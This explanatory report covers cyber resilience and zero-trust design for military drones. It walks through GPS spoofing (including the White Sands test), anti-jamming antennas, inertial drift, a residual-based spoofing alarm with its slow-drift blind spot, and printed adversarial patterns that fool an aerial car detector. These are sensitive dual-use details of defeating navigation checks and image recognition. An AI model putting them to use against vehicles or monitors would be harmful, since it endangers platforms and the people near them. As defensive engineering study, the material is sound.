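# Cyber resilience and zero-trust security for unmanned military platforms

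## How an unmanned platform can be attacked, and what zero trust means

An unmanned platform is an aircraft, ground vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. A remote operator, onboard software, or both steer it. Armed forces use these platforms for reconnaissance, surveillance and combat. Nearly all of them depend on a radio link to an operator, satellite navigation, onboard software, and a shared network that distributes their data. An adversary can attack any of these from a distance.

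Much of the current effort to protect unmanned platforms draws on two ideas, cyber resilience and zero trust. Cyber resilience is the ability to keep working, or fail safely and recover, during and after a successful attack. Zero trust is a security design that checks each request for access rather than trusting a user or device because of its place in the network. It was developed in offices and data centres, where the network is almost always available. Much of the difficulty comes from applying it to a machine that travels out of radio range.

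### One command out, one reading back

Take a small drone whose operator wants it to turn left. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, describe the usual layout. The operator enters the turn at the ground station, the computer and radio from which that person commands the aircraft. The radio link carries the command up. Aboard, the mission computer, which handles communication, cameras and other payloads, receives it and passes it along internal wiring to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the aircraft stable and carries out movement commands. The flight controller changes the speed of the motors and the drone turns. (Some drones have no separate mission computer, and the radio feeds the flight controller directly.)

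An intruder in the ground station can send forged commands without attacking the radio link, and downstream systems cannot distinguish them from real ones. The ground station also usually has a second connection, to a traffic service in civil use or a command network in military use. An attacker can use the station to reach that wider network from the drone's side, or to reach the drone from the network.

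An attacker has more options on the radio link. Jamming drowns the signal in noise so the receiver cannot use it. An eavesdropper can steal video, because consumer drones often send it without encryption, as Sharifi and colleagues note. An attacker who gets between the two ends of the link can also change commands on the way. The survey cites a demonstration in which researchers injected control commands into a drone over a Wi-Fi link whose encryption had long been broken.

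An attacker who gets past the radio can try to alter the software on the mission computer. The link's encryption protects commands only in transit, so it can't stop malicious code on that computer from forging them. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes adversaries who compromise a system before it is first switched on, through doctored firmware, a compromised compiler or code repository, or a malicious change to a chip's design. An attacker who reaches the flight controller can control the motors.

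An attacker can also mislead a drone through its sensors. The satellite receiver works out a position, and the flight controller compares it with the planned track and corrects the difference. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, which leaves them open to spoofing, where an attacker sends a false signal that a receiver or sensor accepts as real. The flight controller then corrects an error that does not exist, so the attacker can steer the drone without forging a command or touching the software. Cameras have a similar weakness, since something placed in the scene can make the recognition software misread what is there. The camera frame then goes to the ground station, where a person may act on it.

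These attack points interact, because a drone's fallback against jamming can depend on a signal that an attacker can spoof. When a small drone loses its link, it may hover, return to its launch point or land, depending on how its owner has set it up. According to Sharifi and colleagues, most small drones navigate only by GPS, including on that return flight. Only some carry inertial sensors, which estimate movement from inside the aircraft and so provide a check on GPS.

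An adversary may also recover a drone that fails to return. *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, the Pentagon's security guidance for computers that control physical equipment, acknowledges that its cyber controls may not suffice once an adversary has physical access, and it relies on fences, locked doors and guards to deal with that problem. A drone lying in a field has none of those protections. Whoever picks it up can study its software and stored data at leisure, and if it holds credentials that still work, they may also be able to get into the wider network.

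The survey covers civil drones under 55 pounds. It helps identify which parts of a military platform could be attacked, but it is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed, because many military platforms have stronger encryption and better navigation receivers.

### Why switching it off is seldom safe

Security staff can reliably deal with a compromised office laptop by taking it off the network, wiping it and reinstalling its software. The user loses an afternoon. Shutting down an unmanned platform during a mission can do more harm. A multicopter that loses its motors falls, a boat without power drifts, and a ground vehicle that stops on a road may block it or be captured by the enemy.

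Operational technology means computers that sense or control physical equipment, such as power plants, pumps and vehicles. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Department of War and other departments, contrasts it with office computing. An attack on an office system often causes a loss of data or service, whereas an attack on operational technology can leave operators unable to monitor or control a physical process, with potentially catastrophic results. A drone's flight controller acts on its readings many times a second, so a false reading can cause a crash before an analyst has opened the alert.

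Randy Resnick, a senior adviser in the Pentagon's zero-trust office, argued in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) that shutting down a sensor or a water control because someone is attacking it is "a denial of service on yourself." He was talking about fixed installations, but the argument applies even more strongly to aircraft, because an aircraft in flight can't be shut down in place the way a pump can.

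The gentler alternatives all have drawbacks. Hovering drains the battery, landing may let the attacker capture the hardware, and flying home relies on a position that could be false. The least bad option depends on what the attacker has compromised, and the software usually has to choose before anyone knows what that is.

For these reasons, CISA's guide calls it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office-style zero trust wholesale to operational technology, and the Department of War warns that standard office security can be dangerous there. Neither document settles whether the same is true of an armed drone. The Department of War's guidance covers the electricity supply that feeds a weapon but leaves the targeting and firing systems inside it to separate guidance. The lessons from pumps and power grids therefore apply to armed drones only by analogy.

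### From the perimeter to the single request

The older way to protect a network is to defend its edge. Firewalls keep strangers out, and a user who has logged in gets broad access to the resources inside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207) that once attackers get past the edge, little stops them from moving from one machine to the next.

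*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207) compares an "implicit trust zone" to an airport boarding area, where everyone counts as safe because they passed one security checkpoint. A drone that relies on an encrypted radio link and checks nothing behind it has the same layout. The link is the checkpoint, and malicious code already in the mission computer is behind it, so the drone treats that code as safe.

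The ideas behind zero trust predate the term. The Defense Information Systems Agency and the Pentagon had worked on a scheme called "black core" that secured individual transactions instead of the network's edge. The Jericho Forum publicised similar ideas in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues define the aim as making accurate decisions on each request and granting the least privilege needed, on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network. Least privilege means that a user or device gets only the rights its task requires. For example, an analyst who needs a drone's video can view it but cannot control where the drone flies.

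They set out seven tenets, which they call an ideal that few systems will meet in full:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect, including small devices and systems that send instructions to actuators.
2. All communication needs protection wherever it takes place. A device earns no trust by sitting on the organisation's own network.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with least privilege, after an evaluation of whoever is asking.
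4. The rules for access are dynamic. They take in the identity of the user, the state of the device and, where useful, behaviour, time and place.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its devices and inherently trusts none.
6. Authentication (who is this?) and authorisation (may they do this?) come before access, and the organisation repeats them as circumstances change.
7. The organisation collects as much as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

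In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or blocks the connection accordingly. Rose and colleagues split the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which acts on it.

In their worked example, an employee wants to reach a personnel database from a laptop. The steps would be the same for a drone's video feed. A small program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine bases its decision on who is asking, whether the laptop's software is patched, how sensitive the video is and current threat reports. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the video feed, for instance by supplying a session key, and encrypted data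 starts to flow. The administrator can close the channel later if time runs out, the user fails a repeat check or an alarm goes off. In this example, the program on the laptop and the gateway together form the enforcement point.

The engine can judge each request alone, which is quick, or compare it with what the same user did before. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. Each request is legitimate on its own, so the engine can detect the theft only by checking the user's history. The drone equivalent is someone using an operator's valid account to send commands the operator never would.

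Zero trust also limits what an attacker can reach after compromising one component. In micro-segmentation, engineers divide a network into small segments and put a gateway in front of each resource or small group of resources. This also works inside a vehicle, where a barrier between the camera's software and the flight controller would keep a compromised camera from reaching the motors. *A Systematic Literature Review of Zero Trust Architecture for UAV Security Systems* (2024) applies segmentation to military drones and suggests that they could keep operating during an attack because unaffected segments could still command them. This argument is based on the design and would still need to be tested in flight. The review also mostly treats the drone as a client requesting data from the network. The harder case is when the drone is the resource and others are requesting that it move.

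Despite its name, a zero-trust architecture always leaves some trust behind the last gateway, and it shifts much of the rest to the decision point. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised policy administrator could open resources to devices that should never have access to them. They also expect most organisations to run zero trust alongside perimeter defences, and the US National Security Agency takes the same view for military networks. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), which builds on the NIST document, uses the slogans "never trust, always verify" and "assume breach", but also states that zero trust augments perimeter security.

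### Resilience, or what happens after the break-in

Cyber resilience concerns what the platform does once a breach is assumed. NIST defines it by four aims: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. Anticipating means staying prepared, which for a drone unit includes deciding before take-off what the aircraft should do if it loses its link. Withstanding an attack means continuing the essential parts of the mission, even in a degraded state. Recovering means restoring what the attack took away, during or after the attack. Adapting means changing the mission or the systems that support it as threats and technology change.

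In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), Ron Ross of NIST used the example of a burglar to explain how resilience differs from prevention. The defenders still try to stop him at the front door, but if he gets in, he finds a vault or a safe in every room. If a red team, testers hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses, breaks into a drone's mission computer, prevention has failed, but whether the drone is resilient depends on whether it could still fly, finish its task or get home.

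In NIST's account, withstanding an attack means that essential functions should carry on even if nobody notices the attack. This is demanding because an intruder may stay hidden for months, or the crew may put the symptoms down to a fault. During recovery, it is also hard to know how far to trust what has been restored.

Safety engineering supplies some of the tools, but they need changes to work against attackers. Engineers have long used checksums, short numbers computed from a piece of software, to detect accidental corruption. An attacker who alters the software can recompute the checksum to match. NIST therefore asks for cryptographic checksums with a digital signature, which an attacker cannot forge without the signing key. Another technique periodically reloads software from a trusted copy, which removes any unauthorized changes. Reloading requires downtime, which is much easier to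 schedule in a hangar than in flight. Both techniques suit a vehicle that operates alone, because neither needs a distant server.

Zero trust overlaps with resilience. NIST's 14 techniques for resilience include restricting privileges and segmenting systems, and NIST recommends placing segments throughout a system, where traditional security often puts them only at the boundary. But the two can conflict, because a zero-trust gateway refuses a request when it lacks evidence, while a resilient vehicle has to keep its essential functions going. If the gateway refuses a command to climb when there is a hill ahead, the vehicle will crash.

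### When the authority is out of reach

Rose and colleagues' architecture needs a network that gives devices basic connectivity, lets them reach an enforcement point, and connects each enforcement point to the policy administrator. A delay or break anywhere along this chain harms the work that depends on it.

In an office, such a break is an outage that someone fixes. Military platforms routinely operate with intermittent connectivity, meaning links that are denied, disrupted, slow or often absent, which military papers abbreviate as DDIL. Rose and colleagues keep the messages that govern access logically separate from the data, but on a drone with one radio both travel over the same radio link, so a jammer that cuts off the video also cuts off the access messages.

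The NIST team suggests placing policy enforcement in a well-secured cloud or replicating it in several locations. Copies on the ground help when one server fails, but not when an aircraft can't reach any of them. The team knew they had left a gap and called for research into what happens when a component becomes unreachable. More than five years later, *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture* (2026), a preprint on autonomous sensing systems, still criticizes existing frameworks for assuming enterprise connectivity in places that lack it.

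The Department of War holds that systems deliberately kept off the network also need zero trust, because insiders, maintenance connections and data carried in on portable media can all bring an attack aboard, and because isolation creates false confidence. Its guidance allows a designer to drop a requirement that cannot apply, after documenting why. For example, a standalone system may have no way to receive threat reports.

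When the link is jammed, the enforcement point on a drone cannot check requests with the system that decides on access. Refusing every request would let an enemy lock the operator out of the aircraft by jamming the link, while accepting every request would let the enemy disable the security in the same way. Engineers can put a copy of the access rules aboard so that these decisions can be made on the drone, but the copy starts to go out of date at take-off and will not show that a credential was stolen an hour later. Rose and colleagues allow access to be granted on an evaluation made only "sometime recently", and their tenet sets no limit on how long ago that can be.

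## The 2012 GPS spoofing test at White Sands and defences for navigation

Most small drones rely on GPS, even to fly home after losing their radio link, so a false position can be more dangerous to them than none. In an outdoor test in June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin showed that it could take control of an unmanned helicopter with false GPS signals. Six months earlier, Iran had displayed an American stealth drone that an Iranian engineer said his country had captured by the same method. The evidence for the Texas team's result is far better than the evidence for the Iranian claim, though people often mention the two together.

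### Why civil signals are easy to imitate

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data on its orbit and clock. A receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until the two line up. The shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, and so how far away the satellite is. With four satellites the receiver can solve for its position in three dimensions and for the error in its own clock. A timing error of one millionth of a second in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres.

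The US military encrypts its own GPS signals. Civil signals follow a published specification so that anyone can build a receiver, but anyone with enough skill can also use it to build a transmitter that produces the same codes. Todd Humphreys, who led the Texas team, told a US House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2012 that civil GPS was like Monopoly money, detailed in design but with no protection against forgery. He called it "the most popular unauthenticated protocol in the world." The real signals are also extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can override them with little power.

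Many receivers run a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, which compares the satellite signals and discards any that are inconsistent with the rest. This works well when one satellite has a faulty clock, but not against a competent spoofer, who forges the whole set of signals to give the same false position. The helicopter in the White Sands test had this check, but it did not prevent the spoofing.

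### What happened at White Sands

The Department of Homeland Security was already planning interference tests at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. It let the Texas team join on condition that the university supplied the staff, equipment and target. The target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter of a type that police forces used. It was about five feet long and weighed about ten pounds.

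The Hornet Mini used an extended Kalman filter to combine GPS with readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer and inertial sensors. Such a filter predicts the aircraft's position from its last known motion, then corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to sensors with smaller expected errors.

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test of 19 June. The operator commanded the helicopter to hover about 60 feet up (50 in Humphreys's testimony), and the autopilot held it there. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team transmitted counterfeit signals that closely matched the real ones and then overpowered them. The receiver switched to the counterfeits at once. The team then made the false position drift upward. The flight controller compensated for this false climb, and the helicopter dropped towards the desert floor. A safety pilot took manual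 control at about ten feet.

The Hornet Mini dived because its filter used GPS vertical speed to predict its height a moment later, and the false climb rate corrupted the estimate. The helicopter took its height from the altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported, so an engineer reading the specification could have concluded that spoofing would not affect its height. An independent sensor protects a drone only if the software stops bad data from other sources from corrupting the same estimate.

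Across the White Sands test and a rehearsal on campus, the team showed short-term control in all three dimensions. They concluded that spoofing could hijack a civil drone, and that crashing one was much easier than steering it. Steering is harder because the false signals break the autopilot's feedback loop, and the attacker has to close it by hand, which requires constantly knowing the drone's true position to within a few metres. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), the team's later journal paper, therefore treats capture and control as separate problems.

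The test was easy for the attacker because the target was hovering nearby in a known place and its owners were cooperating. Michael Toscano, who headed the drone industry's trade association, made most of these points in a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives and added that the software had taken four years to write. Humphreys agreed that the average hacker could not build a spoofing device, but estimated that more than 100 university researchers could with a year's work. He also thought cruder methods could confuse most receivers of the day, if not steer a drone. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* mentions plans to test a moving target at ten kilometres, which would have been much harder.

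Accounts of the helicopter's set-up also differ. Shepard and colleagues describe it as "stock", with no special alterations. The manufacturer, Adaptive Flight, sold its aircraft with a mode for flying without GPS, and according to Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, this mode was off at White Sands because the test required an aircraft that relied on GPS. Both accounts can be true if the mode is a setting. With the mode off, however, the test measured the weakness of a drone that relies on GPS and did not show whether the manufacturer's fallback would have detected the attack and taken over in time.

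Shepard and colleagues recommended requiring spoof-resistant navigation on non-recreational civil drones heavier than 18 pounds. A system would pass if it withstood or detected four standard attacks in a laboratory. The rule would not have covered the Hornet Mini they hijacked in the test, which weighed about ten pounds.

### Iran and the RQ-170

The United States lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone on a CIA mission, on 29 November 2011. Iran first announced that it had shot the aircraft down, then showed it on television, largely intact. In mid-December an engineer who said he was working on the captured drone gave a different account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communication links, which put it on autopilot, and then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in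 Iran while its position readings matched its home base in Afghanistan. He said the damage to its underside was caused by a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

The newspaper did not name the engineer, and nobody has published flight data that would support him. American officials rejected the story, though some of their reasons were weak. Dawn (2011) reported their argument that the drone would have flown home by itself after losing its link, so its failure to return pointed to a malfunction. But the engineer's story depends on exactly that automatic return, so the missing aircraft fits both explanations. Officials also thought jamming unlikely because the control link was encrypted. Encryption stops an enemy from forging commands; it doesn't stop them from drowning the link in noise. (The link also ran up to a satellite, which is a better argument, since a jammer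 on the ground is then badly placed.)

The official inquiries did not settle the matter in public. General Norton Schwartz, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, told Reuters that Iran had nothing to do with the loss but withheld the cause, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*. Fox News reported that investigators in a ten-week CIA review suspected that one of the drone's data streams had sent bad information to its operator, who may then have landed it by mistake. A congressional official familiar with the review firmly blamed an American technical fault, but the investigators could not reproduce the fault and did not have the aircraft.

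The biggest technical problem with Iran's claim that it captured the RQ-170 by spoofing is that a military drone should have been using encrypted GPS. Shepard and colleagues called the claim "highly questionable" for that reason, but noted a conjecture that the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signal. In that case, jamming the military signal and spoofing the civil one might have worked. Whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback is not public. The White Sands test doesn't settle the question, because it used a civil receiver on a civil helicopter. It is well established that the drone lost its link and ended up in Iranian hands in fairly good condition. The spoofing claim remains unproven, and a malfunction is at least as likely.

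### Encrypted military signals

The code in an encrypted signal depends on a secret key, which a receiver needs to generate a matching copy and a forger needs to imitate the signal. The US military has used such a signal for decades, and Toscano told Congress that newly acquired military drones had been required to carry receivers for it since October 2006. Its successor, M-code, is also designed to resist jamming better. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the US began developing M-code in 1999 because of worries about jamming and spoofing of the older signals, including the encrypted one.

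M-code has been slow to reach the troops. The first satellite able to broadcast it was launched in 2005, and the receivers are still arriving. In September 2024 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the Navy planned to finish operational testing of its ship receiver in fiscal year 2025. By July 2026 the expected end of testing for the ship and aircraft cards had moved to fiscal 2027. RNTF's *Light at the end of M-code's tunnel?* (2026), from an advocacy group for backup navigation, points out that the military must still field and install the receivers after testing, and that millions of devices are involved. In October 2026, SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) put full deployment at 2049 or later. The new ground control system for the satellites, called OCX, has also collapsed, and RNTF's *OCX Replacement, Reviving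 R-GPS* (2026) discusses what should replace it. Many American platforms will probably fly with older receivers for the next two decades.

A strong enough jammer can block M-code despite its encryption. An enemy can also record the encrypted signal and rebroadcast it without learning the key, although a receiver with a good clock may notice the delay. The keys have to be on board, where someone who recovers the wreck may look for them. Fitting a military receiver to a cheap drone is a more basic problem. Humphreys described the military receivers of 2012 as bulkier and more expensive than civil ones and restricted to authorised users, which makes them hard to put on an aircraft that a unit expects to lose within days.

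How the software responds to losing the encrypted GPS signal matters as much as the receiver. If it silently switches to civil GPS, an enemy can force that switch by jamming the encrypted signal.

### Authenticated civil signals

Europe's Galileo system offers a service that leaves the signal open to everyone but lets receivers check where its data came from. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational in July 2025. Along with its orbit and clock data, a satellite sends a short tag computed from that data with a secret key. About half a minute later, it broadcasts the key. The receiver, which has stored the data and the tag, uses the key to recompute the tag and compares the two. A forger cannot use the key once it is broadcast, because receivers no longer accept new data tagged with it.

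The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. Each key can be used to calculate an earlier one, but the reverse calculation is infeasible, and the chain ends at a digitally signed root key. The receiver can check all of this with a stored public key and a roughly correct clock, so a platform that is out of contact can verify every message without reaching a server. Verifying every message in this way is close to applying zero trust to a sensor.

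OSNMA authenticates the content of the message, but a receiver computes its position from the message's arrival time. An attacker can therefore capture real Galileo signals and retransmit them with a delay, which keeps the tags valid but makes the measured distances false. Detecting this requires a good clock, an antenna that can sense direction, or a comparison with other sensors. False signals can also go undetected while the receiver waits for the next authentication. Shepard and colleagues noted in 2012 that the American proposals then under discussion left five minutes between authentications of each signal. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in that time, and 450 metres in half a minute.

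### Antennas and other checks on the signal

Satellites are spread across the sky, while a jammer is usually in one place and near the horizon. An array of several small antennas can use this difference. A signal reaches each element at a slightly different moment, depending on its direction. The electronics shift and weight the outputs before adding them, so that whatever arrives from the jammer's direction cancels out and most of the rest survives. Engineers call the direction of cancellation a null. In principle, an array with *n* elements can form at most *n* − 1 independent nulls, so a four-element array can block jammers from up to three directions. The receiver also loses any real satellite in the same part of the sky as a null. Extra elements add size, weight and cost, all of which are tightly limited on a small drone.

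A receiver can also detect spoofing from the direction of the signals, because real ones come from many directions while counterfeits from a single transmitter all come from one. A Cornell University group tried a single-antenna detector based on this idea against the Texas spoofer during the same White Sands trials. According to Humphreys's testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, it detected the spoofing in every trial in which the team used it, in less than a second each time and without false alarms. This is the best measured result for any defence from that week, though it comes from a small number of trials against one transmitter. Humphreys expected a receiver with this feature to cost several times the normal price.

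A cheaper option is to measure the total power in the GPS band and raise an alarm when it jumps. Humphreys thought this would easily have caught the White Sands attack, because his team had made its signals much stronger than the real ones. The alarm would usually miss a spoofer whose signals were only slightly stronger. A receiver can also compare GPS signals across frequencies and with signals from other satellite systems. The attacker then has to forge more signals at once, but the work grows only in proportion to their number. This defence also requires software that compares the signals, which the receivers on sale in 2012 did not do.

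### Inertial navigation and its drift

An inertial system uses no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it by radio. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure rotation. The computer adds these measurements up from a known starting point, but their errors accumulate as well.

Suppose an accelerometer has a constant bias of 0.0098 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. The computer adds the bias up once to get speed and again to get position, so the position error after a time *t* is

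error = ½ × bias × *t*²

After one minute the error is ½ × 0.0098 × 60², or about 18 metres. After ten minutes it is ½ × 0.0098 × 600², or about 1.8 kilometres, because the error grows with the square of the flying time. A sensor with a hundredth of the bias would reduce the ten-minute error to 18 metres, which is why long-range military aircraft carry expensive ones. The formula understates the error of a cheap system because it leaves out gyroscope errors. These tilt the computer's estimate of which way is down, so it counts part of gravity as forward acceleration.

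Most drones therefore use GPS to correct the inertial sensors, and the sensors to bridge gaps in GPS. Each can also be checked against the other. If GPS shows a sudden acceleration that the accelerometers did not measure, something is wrong. Better sensors make this check more sensitive. Humphreys estimated that a spoofer might get a false acceleration of 0.5 m/s² past the sensors of a small drone, but only about 0.1 m/s² past the better sensors of a larger aircraft, provided the larger aircraft's software checks for the mismatch.

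The correction can also corrupt the inertial system. Since the software uses GPS to estimate the bias of each accelerometer, a position error that grows slowly enough can look like sensor bias, and the software will adjust accurate readings to match the false signal. Humphreys warned that the autopilot and a human pilot might both miss such an error. If the drone later detects the spoofing and switches to inertial navigation, it starts from a false position with false corrections. A careful design keeps an estimate from before the spoofing began so that the software can revert to it.

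### Matching camera images to maps

A camera can give a drone a position that does not drift. The drone's computer corrects an image of the ground for the aircraft's height and tilt, then looks for where it best matches a stored satellite image. It usually compares lasting features, such as road junctions, riverbanks and the corners of buildings, because raw brightness changes with the sun. Cruise missiles used an early form of this method decades ago. A simpler method tracks how the ground moves from one frame to the next, without a map. It gives speed and distance travelled, but it drifts, as an inertial system does.

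Map matching and inertial navigation work well together. In the example above, the drone is 18 metres off after a minute, and a map match can remove that error. But the bias has also produced a speed error of about 0.6 metres per second. If the software corrects only the position, the speed error adds another 35 metres over the next minute, on top of the 18 from the bias. The software has to use the match to correct speed as well, and preferably the bias estimate.

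The method depends on seeing something recognisable. Cloud, fog and darkness hide the ground, though a thermal camera helps at night. Open sea has no landmarks, and snow hides many of those on land. Similar fields can produce a high-confidence match in the wrong place. In war, shelling changes the landscape faster than anyone updates the pictures. A drone can do all the matching on board, so losing contact does not affect navigation at first, but its map becomes more outdated each day without an update. An enemy can also interfere with what the camera sees, which the next case covers.

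### The residual test and its blind spot

With two or more sources of position, the software needs a rule for deciding when they disagree too much. The difference between a measured position and the predicted one is called the residual, *r*. Alarming at every large residual would cause constant false alarms, since GPS readings normally jump about by a few metres. A common solution is to keep a running total:

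*S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *b*)

Here *b* is an allowance for normal error. At each update the software adds the size of the residual to the total and subtracts the allowance, and the total never falls below zero. When *S* reaches a set limit, the alarm goes off. With an allowance of 2 metres, a limit of 20 metres and one update per second, a constant error produces the following results:

| Constant error | Change in the total each second | Alarm |
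|---|---|---|
| 10 m | +8 m | after 3 seconds |
| 4 m | +2 m | after 10 seconds |
| 2.5 m | +0.5 m | after 40 seconds |
| 1.9 m | stays at zero | never |

The test is good at catching moderate errors that last, which a simple threshold might let through one by one. It cannot detect a residual, the gap between GPS and the predicted position, that stays below the allowance, however long it continues. A fixed error of 1.9 metres would be harmless, but the error can grow because in most drones the prediction depends on earlier GPS readings. In the worst case, the software accepts each false reading in full and predicts the next position from there. The false position can then move 1.9 metres further away every second without setting off the alarm. After ten minutes the drone is 1,140 metres from where it should be, and *S* is still zero.

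Lowering the allowance to 1.5 metres would let a 1.9-metre error set off the alarm after 50 seconds, but a good deal of ordinary GPS noise would set it off too. It is better to compare GPS with a source that GPS has not corrected. A cheap inertial system can provide that independent check for only about half a minute, because it drifts. With the bias from the earlier example, the inertial position is more than 2 metres off after about 20 seconds, and the running total reaches 20 metres at 33 seconds even when the GPS signal is genuine. A map match has no such time limit, so it is valuable for detecting spoofing even when GPS seems to work.

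An alarm helps only if the drone has another way to navigate. Without a second source of position, even a drone that reliably detects spoofing may have to land where it is. The test also covers only position. A later case discusses monitors that watch the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

### Ukraine and the Middle East

Recent wars have supplied a great deal of evidence that interference is common, and much less on how well particular defences work.

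Some of the better measurements come from ships, because large vessels constantly broadcast their positions, usually taken from their satellite receivers. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted close to a thousand ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Persian Gulf. On 17 June two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days earlier, tracking data had placed *Front Eagle* on land in Iran. This is good evidence of a corrupted position, but it does not show what caused the collision, which the United Arab Emirates attributed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Ship data can also be wrong because crews sometimes falsify their positions.

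Measurements help in checking claims of GPS interference, as an incident over Bulgaria on 31 August 2025 shows. The European Commission announced that a plane carrying its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had lost GPS on its approach to Plovdiv, and that the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia. The tracking service Flightradar24 then published data in which the plane's transponder reported good GPS quality from take-off to landing. The Bulgarian government later backed away from the claim. The flight is poor evidence of Russian interference with aviation, though such interference is well documented around the Baltic and the Black Sea.

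Most of the figures from Ukraine come from the two militaries. Ukraine's air force publishes daily counts of Russian attack drones stopped, and many of its 2025 reports combined those shot down with those "suppressed" by electronic warfare. Even if the totals are accurate, they don't show how many drones failed because of jamming or spoofing.

Wreckage from Russia's Shahed-type drones is more informative. Ukrainian specialists who take it apart have found antenna arrays that suppress signals from chosen directions, first with four elements and by 2025 with as many as sixteen. The source is a party to the war, but the evidence is physical and the trend is consistent across many finds. Russia would probably not keep paying for larger arrays if the smaller ones had been good enough or the larger ones did nothing. This suggests that the antennas help and that Ukrainian jamming kept overcoming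 them, though the wreckage doesn't show how often either side succeeded.

The best-known figures for encrypted signals are older and concern artillery. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that the success rate of American Excalibur shells, which use military GPS, had fallen below ten per cent under Russian jamming. These are one side's internal numbers, and a shell has only seconds to recover a lost signal. They are still consistent with the design, since encryption protects against forged signals but not against jamming. The shells used the older encrypted signal, so the figures don't show how M-code would have performed.

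## Patterns that mislead a drone's image recognition

When a drone loses its radio link, nobody can watch its video. To find vehicles or avoid people by itself, it often relies on a neural network, a program trained on labelled photographs to recognise them. An enemy can print or paint a pattern that makes the network miss an object or report one that isn't there.

Cryptography is little help against these patterns. A digital signature can show that a picture came from the drone's own camera and wasn't altered on the way to the mission computer, but the scene itself may be misleading. Galileo's operators use a secret key to authenticate its messages, and a truck under a printed sheet has nothing comparable. Every zero-trust check can therefore pass even when the drone misidentifies what is below it.

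### Printed patterns on cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), from two Australian universities, ran one of the first outdoor tests of misleading patterns viewed from above. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* describes their attack on YOLOv3, a popular detector at the time, which they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. Such a detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then ignores the boxes below a threshold, often 0.5.

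The team tried a poster of about a square metre for the car's roof and a set of three strips on the ground, which a driver could park between without altering the car. A computer pasted a random pattern into hundreds of photographs of the place and repeatedly adjusted its colours to lower the detector's highest score. It also varied the pattern's size, angle and brightness so that the result would work across many views. This required full access to the detector, which an attacker is unlikely to have, though an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to copy the network from it.

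The researchers printed the patterns, put them on or around three cars, and filmed them from a tenth floor at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. In one example, the strips cut a car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. The table gives the average score with the pattern divided by the average score without it, so 0.25 means the average score fell by three quarters.

| Car | Pattern | Conditions | Street, 40 m | Car park, 60 m |
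|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | roof | parked, sun | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| White | roof | parked, sun | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grey | roof | parked, shade | 0.26 | not tested |
| White | roof | parked, shade | 0.20 | not tested |
| Blue | roof | parked, shade | not tested | 0.21 |
| Grey | roof | moving | 0.34 | not tested |
| White | roof | moving | 0.29 | not tested |
| Grey | ground strips | parked, sun | 0.43 | not tested |
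| White | ground strips | parked, sun | 0.75 | not tested |

Lighting made little difference to how well the pattern worked on the grey car, but on the white car it worked somewhat better in shade. Height seems to matter more. The two cars that the team filmed in the sun at both heights kept much more of their score at 60 metres than at the other height, though the car park also had a different background, camera and pattern, which may account for some of the difference. How much of its score a car keeps can decide whether the detector finds it. A car that normally scores 0.9 drops to about 0.23 at a ratio of 0.25, and the detector misses it. At a ratio of 0.75 it scores about 0.68, and the detector still finds it.

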